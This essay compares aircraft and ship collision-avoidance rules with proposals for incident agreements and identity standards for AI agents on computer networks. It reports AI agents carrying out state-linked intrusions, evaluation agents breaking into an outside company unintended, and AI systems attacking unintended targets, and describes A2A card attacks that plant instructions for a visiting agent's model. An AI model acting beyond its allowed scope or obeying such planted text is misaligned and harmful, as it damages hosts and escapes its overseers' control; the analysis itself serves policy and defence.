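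Occasionally both aircraft detect the threat at the same moment and choose the same direction. The aircraft with the lower 24-bit number keeps its instruction to climb or descend, and the other reverses its own. States receive these numbers in blocks, and Russia's block is lower than America's, so a Russian airliner would always win this tie against an American one. Americans have little reason to resent this, because climbing is no better than descending.

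FAA safety studies estimated that TCAS would reduce near-collisions by more than 90%. A later European calculation put the collision risk with TCAS at 4.9% of the risk without it. Both figures come from models. TCAS also causes a few near-collisions that would not otherwise happen.

False alarms are common. In over two-thirds of European cases, TCAS ordered a manoeuvre while the aircraft were still at least as far apart as controllers require. The decision rule described earlier justifies such a low threshold, since a false alarm usually changes an aircraft's altitude by a few hundred feet, while a missed threat could kill hundreds of people. An armed patrol vessel can't use such a low threshold for opening fire, because a false alarm might lead it to sink a harmless ship.

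### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, unaware that TCAS was ordering them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on board.

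Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. But a controller usually learns of a TCAS order only when a pilot reports it, and a crew that receives conflicting instructions may assume that the controller already knows about the order and has a better solution.

Much the same thing had happened over Japan seventeen months earlier. TCAS ordered a Boeing 747 to climb and a DC-10 to descend. The DC-10 followed its order, but the 747's crew obeyed a controller's instruction to descend. The pilots saw each other and swerved in time, but the violent manoeuvres injured 100 people.

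German investigators found that the international instructions on TCAS had been incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets these rules, tightened them in 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS order even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless obeying would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports the order, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path and is no longer responsible for keeping the two aircraft apart.

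Pilots do not reliably follow TCAS orders, even though the rule is clear. EUROCONTROL's check of radar recordings found that eight seconds after a first order, pilots were following it correctly in only 55% of cases. The other responses were too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction. When a crew disobeys, the other aircraft can be worse off than if the disobedient crew had no TCAS, because it has given up one of its two directions, up or down. On many newer Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the order while the pilots watch.

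The collision also drew attention to a flaw in the software. TCAS could reverse orders that weren't working, but not while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude. Eight more such cases occurred in European airspace in the five years after Überlingen. A new version detects when one crew is not following its order and reverses the order to the crew that is. It does this only if ten seconds have passed since the first order and at least four remain before the aircraft meet. Standards bodies approved the new version in 2008, but Europe did not make it compulsory until December 2015, more than thirteen years after the collision.

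### ACAS X

Engineers wrote the fixed rules in TCAS by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, they assigned penalties to outcomes such as collisions, needless alerts and reversed orders. A computer then worked out in advance which action has the lowest expected penalty in each situation, and the aircraft carries the results as a table. Every second, ACAS X estimates where both aircraft may be going, allowing for sensor error, and looks up the best action in the table. It applies the same reasoning as the patrol vessel's threshold on a much larger scale, and regulators have examined its penalties.

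The same inputs always lead to the same order. ACAS X also exchanges compatible messages with TCAS, so an airline can install it before others do. In a European simulation of 12 million flight hours, it issued 638 orders, compared with 1,624 from TCAS. It reduced the remaining collision risk by 16% to 24% when pilots followed their orders, and by about 47% when one pilot did not. TCAS did slightly better in one altitude band when both aircraft had collision avoidance equipment.

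The FAA began funding research on ACAS X in 2009. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* (2022) records that the ICAO council adopted the international standard on 7 March 2022. Europe approved the system for use in March 2025, about sixteen years after the funding began, which is a long time for a system that only has to issue climb or descend instructions to pilots.

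A version for larger drones, ACAS Xu, can order turns as well as climbs and descents, and can carry them out automatically if the operator chooses that option. It can also use radar to avoid aircraft without transponders, which ordinary TCAS cannot detect. Europe had not approved it as of April 2025.

### Writing the steering rules in code

The COLREGs have three main steering rules for two engine-driven vessels that can see each other and risk colliding:

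- Head-on: When the vessels meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses, both turn right, so that they pass left side to left side.
- Crossing: The vessel that has the other on its right gives way, and avoids passing in front of it if possible.
- Overtaking: A vessel coming up from behind keeps clear of the one it is passing.

When one vessel has to give way, the other must at first hold its course and speed. It may act once the first vessel is clearly failing to give way, and it must act once the first vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. Like TCAS, the rules assign compatible roles without negotiation. But TCAS calculates when a threat exists, whereas ships' officers have to judge this using rules that contain very few numbers.

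Programmers therefore need help from people who know how sailors apply the rules. *Codifying Good Seamanship into Machine Executable Rules* (Salter, 2018) describes how a master mariner, a fully qualified merchant captain, explained the rules to researchers on the British project MAXCMAS. The project's partners included Rolls-Royce, Lloyd's Register and a maritime academy.

One way to make a rule precise is temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen and by when. For ship A, the core of the head-on rule could look like this:

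G ( head_on(A, B) → F≤60 ( right_turn(A) ≥ 35° ) )

G means "always", the arrow means "if, then", and F≤60 means "at some point in the next 60 seconds". So whenever ship A is meeting ship B head-on, A must turn right by at least 35 degrees within a minute. A second formula, with A and B swapped, applies the same rule to ship B.

The programmer also has to define "head_on". It could be true whenever the courses are within six degrees of opposite and the ships would pass less than a mile apart in the next twelve minutes. Only the 35-degree turn has a legal basis among these numbers. *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues, 2018) reports that courts have treated 35 degrees as the smallest turn another ship can readily notice. Courts have also held ships partly to blame for collisions after smaller turns.

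The other numbers are the programmer's choices, and different choices can conflict. Suppose two ships on opposite courses would pass half a mile apart, each on the other's right. Ship A's program treats any passing distance under a mile as a collision risk, so it turns right, toward B's path. Ship B's program sets the limit at a third of a mile, so it holds its course. At 15 knots, A's 35-degree turn would close the half-mile gap in about three and a half minutes. Both programs followed the head-on rule as their designers defined it, but they made the encounter more dangerous.

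Engineers can at least check that a single program does what its designers intended. Costello and Xu (2023), in *Generating certification evidence for the certification of collision avoidance*, turned the COLREGs into a specification for uncrewed US Navy ships and used formal methods, meaning mathematical checks on software, to confirm that it met the requirements. They tested the resulting protocol on scenarios that the Navy uses to certify human officers. They also applied it to a fatal naval accident and concluded that it would have prevented the collision. That is encouraging, but an accident whose cause is already known is an easier test than an unforeseen one. The work also assumes open ocean, good visibility and only two ships.

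Many other claims of success are hard to assess. Woerner and colleagues found that researchers often called their programs compliant without saying which rules they meant or how well the programs followed them. As the rule requires, one program never turned left in a head-on meeting, but it did not favour turns large enough for the other ship to notice. Woerner and colleagues proposed scoring each encounter from 0 to 100% for compliance and rating safety separately, since a ship can obey the rules and still pass too close.

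Scores can also penalise behaviour that the formula allows, such as turning right by 35 degrees and then immediately back. A more recent system with US Navy funding combines twelve measures into a score between 0 and 1. The closest distance between the ships counts three times as much as most other measures. In one simulated crossing, a simple program gave way but weaved and changed speed several times. It came within 1.89 miles of the other ship, against a target of 2, and scored 0.74. A similar run with one clear turn and a closest distance of 1.97 miles scored 0.99. Neither run came close to a collision, but the weaving would have confused an officer on the other ship. The system does not yet have a pass mark. One proposal is to score human officers in the Navy's training simulators and require software to match them.

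### Good seamanship and crowded waters

The COLREGs also require whatever precautions "the ordinary practice of seamen" calls for. The rules could not list these precautions, and much of the text is deliberately vague so that captains can use judgement. Marine Link's *Autonomous Cargo Ships and New Collision Regulations* (2022) points out that the rules do not define "risk of collision", "close-quarters" or "safe distance". Captains therefore issue standing orders that tell their officers what distances to keep, and two captains may reasonably choose different ones.

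Most of the steering rules apply only when one ship can see the other. American courts have held that this means seeing with the human eye, not by radar, and it is unclear whether an infrared camera would count. Many ships also signal their turns by whistle, so a machine would have to recognise that one short blast means the other ship is turning right.

Costello and Xu describe how the US Navy develops this judgement in people. A typical commanding officer has about fifteen years of service, including at least five in surface ships, and must pass an oral board. The officer on watch has less experience but has standing orders to call the captain when in doubt. A ship with nobody aboard and no link to its base can't refer a decision to anyone, so its designers have to specify what it does when no rule clearly applies.

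The duty of the vessel that should hold its course is particularly hard to code. The vessel may turn into the path of a ship that was about to give way if it acts too early, and if it waits too long, neither ship can prevent the collision. A program can quickly test hundreds of combinations of its own ship's course and speed to check whether any would still avoid the other ship. But the legal duty to act depends on what the *other* ship can still do, so the program must estimate how tightly that ship can turn.

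The rules can contradict one another when several vessels meet. If a ship has one vessel crossing from its left and another from its right, the crossing rule requires it to hold its course for the first and give way to the second. The COLREGs allow a captain to depart from the usual rules in special circumstances but don't say what to do instead. Five ships form ten pairs, and a solution for one pair may undo the solution for another.

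Aircraft face this problem too, but it is easier for them because they can change altitude. TCAS exchanges messages with one aircraft at a time, then looks for a single instruction that takes its own aircraft above or below all the others, or above some and below the rest. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that the result may not give the full clearance from every aircraft. Ships can only manoeuvre horizontally, although they can usually slow down or stop.

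### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency responsible for the COLREGs, has reviewed how they apply to autonomous ships. According to Marine Link, the IMO concluded that the current rules should remain the reference point and keep as much of their content as possible. It thought new interpretations would be enough for automated ships with a crew aboard. For ships without a crew, it favoured amendments but did not decide which terms, lights and sound signals to change.

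The IMO has also been drafting a safety code for these ships. As of mid-2025, it planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one by 2030, which would take effect in 2032. The code cannot change the steering rules, because those are in the COLREGs, a separate treaty that governments would have to amend.

Marine Link proposes a special light and a radio label for ships under autonomous control, and an annex fixing detection ranges and the points at which a ship must begin to manoeuvre. The light would have the same weakness as the markings proposed for military drones, since nobody on another ship could check that it was accurate. The annex would be more useful because, if it set one passing distance for everyone, ships A and B in the head-on example would agree on whether there was a risk.

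### Identity signals and false tracks

Collision rules are of little use if a machine is wrong about who or where the other party is. Most large merchant ships broadcast their name, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), though warships may leave it off. Anyone with a receiver can read the messages, but they carry no proof of who sent them.

In June 2021, false AIS tracks showed the British destroyer *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen* leaving Odesa at night and sailing to within about two miles of the entrance to Russia's naval base at Sevastopol. Webcams showed both ships still at the pier in Odesa. Days later, *Defender* had a confrontation with Russian forces off Crimea. Nobody has publicly established who created the false tracks.

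A Russian officer at Sevastopol could have checked the radar and found no ships there, but a program that watched only AIS could not, nor could a journalist or an official far away. Anthony and colleagues count intrusions into warships' computers among the risks that did not exist when the superpowers negotiated INCSEA, but someone can fake an AIS track without breaking into a ship's computers.

American rules require most drones to broadcast a similar signal, called remote identification. It gives an identifier, the drone's position and the position of its operator or takeoff point. The signal helps police find a careless hobbyist, but an attacker can switch it off or transmit the identity of a drone that isn't there. As in the patrol vessel example, such a signal stays useful only while few senders fake it.

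Collision avoidance equipment in aircraft is harder to fool because it measures distance itself. ACAS X also uses the satellite positions that other aircraft broadcast, but it checks them against replies to its own interrogations and ignores any broadcast that fails the check. The version for small drones relies mainly on broadcast positions, so it is easier to fool. False satellite signals can also set off a ground proximity warning in an airliner at cruising height. That warning takes priority, so the collision avoidance equipment stops issuing orders until ten seconds after the warning ends.

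### Which conditions hold between rivals

TCAS works because both crews want to avoid a collision, one organisation sets the rules, regulators certify the equipment, and the system selects from very few actions. Rival militaries could fairly easily reproduce the small set of actions. Two patrol drones might need only to turn right, slow down or stop, and a published number could break ties.

Russia, China and the United States are rivals, but all three already belong to both ICAO and the IMO, and the COLREGs apply to warships on the high seas. ICAO's rules mostly leave military aircraft to their own governments, so the three share fewer rules for military encounters in the air. Even at sea, nobody has settled the distances that two programs would need to agree on.

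Certification is harder to share. All four manufacturers of TCAS II are American, and their products contain the same collision avoidance logic, which regulators can test. A Chinese or Russian admiral would be unlikely to accept American equipment that could steer a warship. Each side could instead build its own equipment to a published specification and test it against the other's in joint exercises. But a navy, unlike an airline, might have reason to change the software secretly before a crisis, so the tests would show only how the equipment behaved on the day.

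Rivals cannot assume that the other side will do whatever it takes to avoid a collision. If a destroyer turns away from a ship cutting across its bow, the other side may treat that as a victory, whereas two airliners lose nothing their governments care about when one climbs and the other descends. The TCAS method would be easy to abuse between rivals. An aircraft that receives the message "do not pass above" accepts the restriction without any check on the sender's motives, so a hostile pilot could use the message to push the other aircraft down.

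Military pilots already opt out of TCAS when it would interfere with an interception. When fighters intercept an airliner openly, EUROCONTROL advises them to switch off their altitude reports so that the airliner's TCAS can't order an escape that the fighter pilots might mistake for an unfriendly act. For a covert approach, they switch off every civil signal well before they come within 14 miles. These procedures make sense for a fighter checking on an airliner that has stopped answering its radio, but they also mean that TCAS protects an airliner from a fighter only while the fighter's pilot leaves the transponder on.

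## Whether rules made for the sea fit computer networks

Crews of two ships on a collision course can measure the distance and closing speed between them, but programs on a computer network have neither, and one may not detect the other. In December 2021 the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank, published two essays on whether governments could adapt INCSEA to networks. Alexander Klimburg, who directed the secretariat of a global commission on the stability of cyberspace, argued for trying. Benjamin Bahney, Jonathan Reiber and Brandon Williams called INCSEA a poor model. Both essays dealt with human hackers, and AI agents have since changed some of the facts they relied on.

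### INCSEA rewritten for networks

Klimburg treats the idea as a thought experiment and goes through INCSEA article by article. Article I defines ships and aircraft, so a network version would seem to need a definition of a cyber weapon. Klimburg expects negotiators to have trouble agreeing on one. He would instead prohibit certain effects, such as interfering with a service, whatever tool caused them. This approach suits AI agents well because an agent can write new code for each target, which would quickly make a list of banned programs out of date.

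Klimburg's substitute for the COLREGs is a set of eleven voluntary norms for state behaviour that a United Nations expert group agreed in 2015. This is probably the weakest substitution. The COLREGs specify which way an officer should turn when another ship appears ahead, but the UN norms contain nothing about what a program should do when it finds another program on the same server. They cover what governments should refrain from doing, such as attacking critical infrastructure. Klimburg cites a critic who thinks the 1998 US-China maritime agreement largely failed for lack of common rules of the road. A network agreement built on the UN norms could have the same gap.

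Article III translates better. Its ban on simulated attacks becomes a rule about what intruders leave behind. Large encrypted files sometimes turn up in the networks of a power grid, where there is little intelligence to collect, so the owner has little reason to read them as anything but preparation for an attack. The ban on shining searchlights at a ship's bridge becomes a ban on excessive scanning. Scanning means sending messages to many computers to see which ones answer. Klimburg accepts that some scanning is normal, but too much can convince a defender that a serious attack is coming, and can disrupt the network by itself. The rule against manoeuvring through busy shipping lanes becomes a ban on exercises and peacetime operations that disturb civilian services.

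The most original part is what Klimburg calls "cyber embarrassment", in which an intruder forces a defender to harm itself or others, just as a ship can crowd another into a risky turn. For example, if spies get so deep into a foreign ministry's network that the ministry has to disconnect from the internet, citizens in trouble abroad can't reach it for help.

Klimburg adapts the article on aircraft to protect undersea cables and satellites. States could keep tapping cables but would have to avoid cutting one by accident. He also borrows the 1989 agreement's special caution areas, where the parties would ban all cyber activity. These areas might include the networks that control nuclear weapons and the large exchange points that link the internet's networks.

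Each country would name technical contacts for follow-up, and a caller who got no answer could contact increasingly senior officials, up to a cabinet minister. Klimburg also wants the military commands that carry out cyber operations to meet regularly, as the navies do. Without such meetings, he argues, a hotline can be of little use. The United States and Russia set one up for cyber incidents in 2013 and, by his account, used it once, in 2016, to little effect.

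### Russia's offer of 2020

Russia had proposed something similar in September 2020, a little over a year before the essays appeared. *Statement by H.E. Mr. Vladimir Putin, President of the Russian Federation* (Putin, 2020) offered the United States an agreement on preventing incidents "in the information space" and named INCSEA as the model. The package also included regular high-level talks, permanent communication channels and mutual guarantees against interference in internal affairs, including elections. Putin also wanted all states to promise not to strike first by digital means.

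Austin and Stronell (2020), in *Putin’s call for a US–Russia cyber reset will fall on deaf ears*, gave Putin's proposal little chance. A senior US Justice Department official called it "dishonest rhetoric and cynical and cheap propaganda" in October, while announcing charges over cyberattacks that he blamed on Russia (Demers, in *Remarks by Assistant Attorney General for National Security John C. Demers*).

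Klimburg thinks Washington had understandable reasons to refuse. Western governments expected cheating, because nobody could verify most of a cyber treaty's terms. They did not want to suggest that existing international law was inadequate, or that states should run the internet. Russia also tends to treat unwelcome news and opinion as a kind of attack, and a bilateral deal would have given Putin the standing of an equal.

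Most of these reasons concern the particular offer and who made it. Klimburg reports that a former State Department official recalled raising the idea of an INCSEA for cyberspace in talks among several countries before Russia did. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, quotes two prominent Americans who saw merit in a limited arrangement, including the political scientist Joseph Nye, who wrote in 2019 of negotiating "rough rules of the road". Klimburg himself proposes a voluntary text among many states that would not require anyone to count cyber forces. It would also leave out propaganda, which he expects to be the hardest point to settle.

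### The case against

Bahney and colleagues think the comparison fails because cyberspace has no high seas. Every server and router is in some country and belongs to someone, so even a hacker who conceals their location is on someone else's property. INCSEA regulates ships that have an equal right to be where they are, whereas two intruders on a company's server have no right to be there, and any data they damage belongs to the company.

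Bahney and his co-authors also doubt that two hackers meeting in a network could hurt anyone. The hackers may come across each other's traces, but they can't physically collide as ships can. To do as much harm as a collision, one of them would have to cause irreversible damage, and that damage would have to amount to an armed attack to risk a war. They consider this unlikely.

If so, INCSEA's main prohibitions, which are against brandishing weapons, would serve no purpose on computer networks. The essay finds no record of one country's military hackers threatening another's strategic weapons, and no network equivalent of a bomber opening its doors above a ship. Hackers do not show each other their malware to intimidate.

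Finally, the political will of 1972 was missing. The United States, China and Russia did not share a view of how cyberspace affected the risk of war, and major arms control treaties had recently collapsed. Better relations would not have been enough, because the idea did not address Washington's main concerns, which included theft of commercial secrets, interference in elections and Russia's tolerance of ransomware gangs. The authors acknowledged that a major crisis or new leaders could quickly change the politics.

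### Intrusions by AI agents

In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state. According to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), AI agents carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign. In another case, attackers used models from Anthropic and OpenAI together to break into Mexican government bodies and water utilities. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* also describes an attack that Taiwan announced in August 2026. One security company concluded that agents had explored government systems, removed data and then moved to the government's IT suppliers.

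People chose the targets in those cases. In July 2026, however, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into an outside company, Hugging Face, without OpenAI intending it. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, also disclosed incidents from cybersecurity evaluations within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure.

Armed forces want such agents too. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, describes documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, a US Army Cyber Command program. Its agents would move through networks by themselves, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". The same command has planned a whole defensive team of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Its commander says the command is constantly refining human oversight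 of AI (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*).

*When AI Runs the Operations*, a March 2026 Just Security article, suggests that agents could run whole campaigns without human direction before the end of the decade. Its threshold is work that would take tens of experienced hackers several months. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that two models could each complete a simulated 32-step intrusion without help, although the networks were small and poorly defended.

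These incidents show what agents can do on a network, but none was a meeting between two governments' agents, so they bear on the 2021 argument only indirectly.

### Meetings that can do damage

The claim that intruders do no harm when they meet has weakened most. It was most plausible when the intruders were people, who could notice a rival's traces and leave them alone. Just Security's March article attributes some of the restraint in past cyber conflict to human operators who could pause an operation or call it off. An agent ordered to neutralise threats may treat another agent as a threat. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that AI systems had already knowingly attacked systems that were not their intended targets.

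Agents are worth very little because an owner can start another copy of one that a rival deletes, so a clash between them is less likely to start a war than the loss of a drone. The host has more to lose than the agents' owners. If two agents on a water utility's server change passwords and shut down programs to lock each other out, the utility may lose control of its pumps even if neither government meant to harm it.

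Such accidents could be unlikely in any one meeting and still become common if agents meet often enough. If one meeting in 100,000 disables a service, human teams that meet a hundred times a year would cause one failure every thousand years on average, while agents that meet a million times a year would cause ten failures a year.

Most of these failures would fall far short of an armed attack, so Bahney and his co-authors still make a good case about the risk of war. The main exception is a network that carries both nuclear and ordinary military traffic. A government that found an unknown agent there during a crisis could take it for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces, and might have only minutes to decide.

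Agents also make "cyber embarrassment" much more plausible as a dangerous manoeuvre. In Klimburg's example, foreign ministry officials have to decide to disconnect, but a defending program that follows the threshold rule described earlier would disconnect automatically. A visitor could then take the ministry offline by looking suspicious, without breaking into anything. Even a commercial agent comparing prices could do this if the defending program were too sensitive.

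A limit on scanning would be easier to program than a rule to stay "well clear", because software can count messages. But if the limit were 1,000 probes a minute from any one source, an owner with fifty agents at fifty addresses could send 50,000 a minute while every agent obeyed the rule. A navy can't split up a destroyer in this way. The limit would have to apply to the owner's total, which the defender can't calculate without knowing which agents have the same owner.

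The 2021 objection holds for brandishing weapons. A ship's gun works just as well after everyone has seen it, but an intruder who reveals a way into a network usually loses it when the defender fixes the flaw.

### Rules for trespassers

The use of agents has not given computer networks an equivalent of the high seas, which belong to no state. An agent on a foreign network is more like the American ships off Crimea in 1988, which the Soviet Union thought had no right to be there, than a destroyer in the Norwegian Sea. A government that accepted rules for how intruders should operate safely might seem to accept the intrusion itself. China's defence minister made much the same complaint in 2023 about codes of conduct for foreign warships.

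Naval signals also suit agents poorly when they need to hide. A frigate shadowing a destroyer reveals nothing by announcing its course, because the destroyer's crew can already see it, but a spying agent that announced itself would risk removal by the defender. Submarines also rely on staying hidden, and INCSEA has no rules for encounters between them. The naval signals are therefore most useful for agents that don't need to hide, such as those that defend a network, do business on it or have strayed onto it.

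One advantage of networks for written signals is that computers already exchange data in precisely specified forms. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that this is partly why autonomous systems operate more easily there than in the physical world. An agent could parse a standard message without having to make out a flashing light in bad weather. But the paper also discusses the objection that agents are brittle and may take harmless traffic for a target, particularly when an opponent feeds them misleading data, a problem that a clear signal format would not solve.

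The 1989 agreement is a better model for stray agents than INCSEA. It covers soldiers who cross a border by mistake, so it works on territory that clearly belongs to one side. A network version could require a stray agent to stop, name its owner and follow the host's instructions for leaving. The July intrusion is the nearest case so far, since nobody at OpenAI had ordered it. An agent that does not recognise it has strayed will do none of this, so its owner would also need to be required to warn the host. Spies could also pretend their agents were lost, but they would gain less from the excuse if the rule made a stray agent hand over a list of everything it had copied.

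The objection about the high seas doesn't apply to Klimburg's special caution areas either, because both sides are meant to keep out of them. Just Security's March article urges states to promise not to use autonomous agents against nuclear command systems. States can keep that promise only if their agents recognise such a system when they reach one, but no military wants to show its rivals where its systems are. A digital "keep out" sign would show attackers where the most valuable targets were, and owners of ordinary servers could copy it to protect themselves. Some American analysts suspect that certain nuclear powers have deliberately mixed their nuclear and conventional command systems to discourage attacks on either. An agent could withdraw from any military network it can't identify, but its owner would have to give up a good deal of espionage.

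### Political will since 2021

The political objection is weaker for China than it was. The AI dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 suggest at least some shared wish to avoid accidents. But the two governments have not agreed to restrain their own cyber operations, and the channel would do little about the spying and theft that Bahney and his co-authors considered more important. Relations with Russia provide much less basis for an agreement.

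Militaries interested in cyber agents might still accept an agreement, since the Soviet navy was expanding when it accepted INCSEA. But the naval negotiators could work from a record of collisions and close passes, while cyber commanders have no comparable public list of dangerous encounters between agents. Negotiators of a cyber agreement would have to base their rules partly on guesswork, which is a reason to start with narrow ones.

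### Agents without a flag

The difficulty of attribution, or establishing who was behind an act, has become a stronger objection. A warship's markings show which government is responsible for it. Klimburg replies that identification is hard at sea too, especially with submarines, and that keeping cyber forces apart does not depend on proving who carried out an attack. He is right about rules of action, because each government can order its own agents to obey them. But repair does require attribution, because an American delegation can't usefully complain at a yearly review about an agent it can't connect to the other side.

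The campaign of September 2025 shows how complicated this can get. A group that Anthropic linked to China used an American company's software against targets around the world. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the attackers used its product. If they had downloaded an open model and run it on their own machines, no AI company could have watched them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that attackers already divide their work among several models and suppliers, so no single company sees all of it. They expect hostile agents to vary their methods and blend in with the legitimate agents on a network.

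Private operators make it harder still to say which government is responsible. Lowenstein Sandler notes that the summer's disclosures raised questions of authority and accountability because companies had affected outside systems without acting for any government. According to Just Security's August article, a presidential memorandum of August 2026 directs officials to let approved American firms carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under federal supervision. If intelligence agencies cannot clearly show that a group is connected to a foreign government, the firms may assume that it is not. The memorandum does not exclude AI agents, so a contractor's agent could attack a group that Washington considers a gang but another government regards as its own service.

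There is more doubt about who controls an agent than any navy would accept about who commands a ship. To reduce it, Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that agents dealing with critical infrastructure carry a credential that others can verify. An attacker has little reason to carry an accurate one, but an agent that had entered a network by mistake could use its credential to show the host whom to contact.

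## Identity and messaging standards for software agents

When one firm's agent contacts another firm's server today, the server usually treats it like any other program. The server's owner can see a network address and a line of text in which the sender names its software, but neither is good evidence of who sent the request. Anyone can copy another program's line of text, and the address often belongs to a cloud company that rents computers to many customers. The owner can answer the request, slow the sender down or block it, usually without knowing who is responsible for the agent.

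Since 2025, engineers have written standards for agents that do work for each other and for websites that want to recognise automated visitors. Both kinds of standard help with identification, but they contain few signals that two agents could use if they interfered with each other.

### How Agent2Agent works

Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0* that the protocol's developers froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026 and that more than 150 organisations support it. Researchers in the 1990s and 2000s had tried formal languages such as KQML and FIPA-ACL, whose messages expressed beliefs, intentions and commitments, but the languages proved too rigid for open-ended use.

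Suppose a delivery company's agent uses the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol to request a route from a mapping company's agent. It first fetches the mapping agent's card, a short file usually published at a standard address on the owner's website. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the card to give the agent's name, version and skills, and the addresses where it accepts requests, but the name of the company that runs the agent is optional.

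The card can also list the ways a caller may prove its identity. The delivery company has to obtain a password or token beforehand, for instance by opening an account. Its agent then sends this credential with every request, and the mapping agent must check it each time. The delivery agent should also check the certificate of the mapping company's server, as a web browser does. An agent can therefore find a stranger's card without preparation, but if the card requires credentials, the agent can't do much more until somebody has arranged access.

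Next, the delivery agent sends a message containing text, a file, a link or structured data. The mapping agent can answer at once or open a task, which has its own number and a state that both agents can follow, such as accepted, in progress, waiting for more information or finished. Google Cloud defines "rejected" as the state of a task that the agent has decided not to perform. The mapping agent returns the finished route as an artifact, A2A's term for the output of a task. The delivery agent can ask to cancel the task before it is finished, but the request may fail.

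Both agents also need to use the same version of the protocol. Version 1.0 renamed the task states, so software written for an earlier version may not recognise the new names. If a client leaves out its version number, the other agent must assume version 0.3. A lost digit can cause similar trouble with the naval signal book.

The card can be false. The second part of Ghumare's guide describes two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks has identified. In one, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that other agents send their work to the attacker. In the other, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions, which the visiting agent's language model reads. Owners can sign their cards cryptographically, which exposes any later change. But an attacker can sign a card too, so the visiting agent still has to decide whether it trusts the organisation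 that holds the key.

### Signed visitors to websites

Websites often get requests from agents whose owners have no account with them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on how these agents could identify themselves. Meunier and Major (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Google, wrote the group's September 2026 draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*.

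The agent's owner publishes a public key at a web address and keeps the matching private key secret. Each request carries that address and a signature made with the private key. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature and can store the key for later visits. The agent and the website need no earlier contact, so this method suits unplanned encounters better than A2A does.

A valid signature proves only that somebody with the private key signed the request. Meunier and Major point out that it does not show who operates the agent, whether its purpose is benign or whether it has permission for what it is doing. The owner can also abandon one web address and start again at another. A signed agent is rather like a ship with a hull number but no flag, because an observer can recognise it again but cannot tell which government to complain to.

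Others can also copy signed requests. The signature must cover the name of the website and an expiry time, which the draft recommends setting no more than 24 hours ahead. If the signature covers nothing else, anyone who obtains a signed request can attach its signature to a different request to the same site until the signature expires. Owners can prevent most of this by signing more of the request, but the draft does not require them to.

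A companion proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), describes a card that can give a website the agent's contact address, its purpose, how many requests to expect and how to slow the agent down. This is close to what a watch officer wants to know about an approaching ship. However, every entry is optional, and the drafters had not settled a format for the two entries on request rates. That version expired on 27 November 2026.

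### Standards bodies and agent identity

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a February concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks how an agent might convey the intent of its actions and how its owner could keep a log that nobody can secretly alter. An encounter protocol would need answers to both questions. But the first stage of the NIST project covers agents that organisations run inside their own systems and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones most likely to cause an ambiguous contact.

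The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST has continued with a series of posts, including Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Starting with internal agents is reasonable because a company can enforce rules on its own software, but it postpones the harder problem of dealing with agents from outside the company.

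Many other groups are working on parts of the subject. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, lists more than half a dozen and finds less duplication than one might expect between the W3C, which sets standards for the web, and the IETF. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes an identity framework that its backers want to use across many agent protocols.

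One session at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco, dealt with tracing what agents do and on whose behalf. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what such identification means for the people the agents act for. Identifying a warship doesn't raise concerns about personal privacy, but an agent that shops for somebody may reveal that person's habits to every site it visits. An encounter protocol for commercial agents would therefore need a way to reach whoever is responsible without necessarily naming the customer.

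### What the standards leave out

The table compares A2A and the IETF's signed requests with the four parts of an encounter protocol.

| Part | Agent2Agent | Signed web requests | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identification** | A card, credentials and an optional signature | Proof that the sender holds a key published at a known address | A responsible owner whom others can reach quickly |
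| **Signalling** | Progress of a task | Room for a signed statement of intent | Agreed words for interference, loss of control and similar trouble |
| **Rules of action** | Access checks, and limits that each owner sets | Each website's own policy | What to do when no answer comes |
| **Repair** | Each owner's own logs | No procedure | A record that both owners can review |

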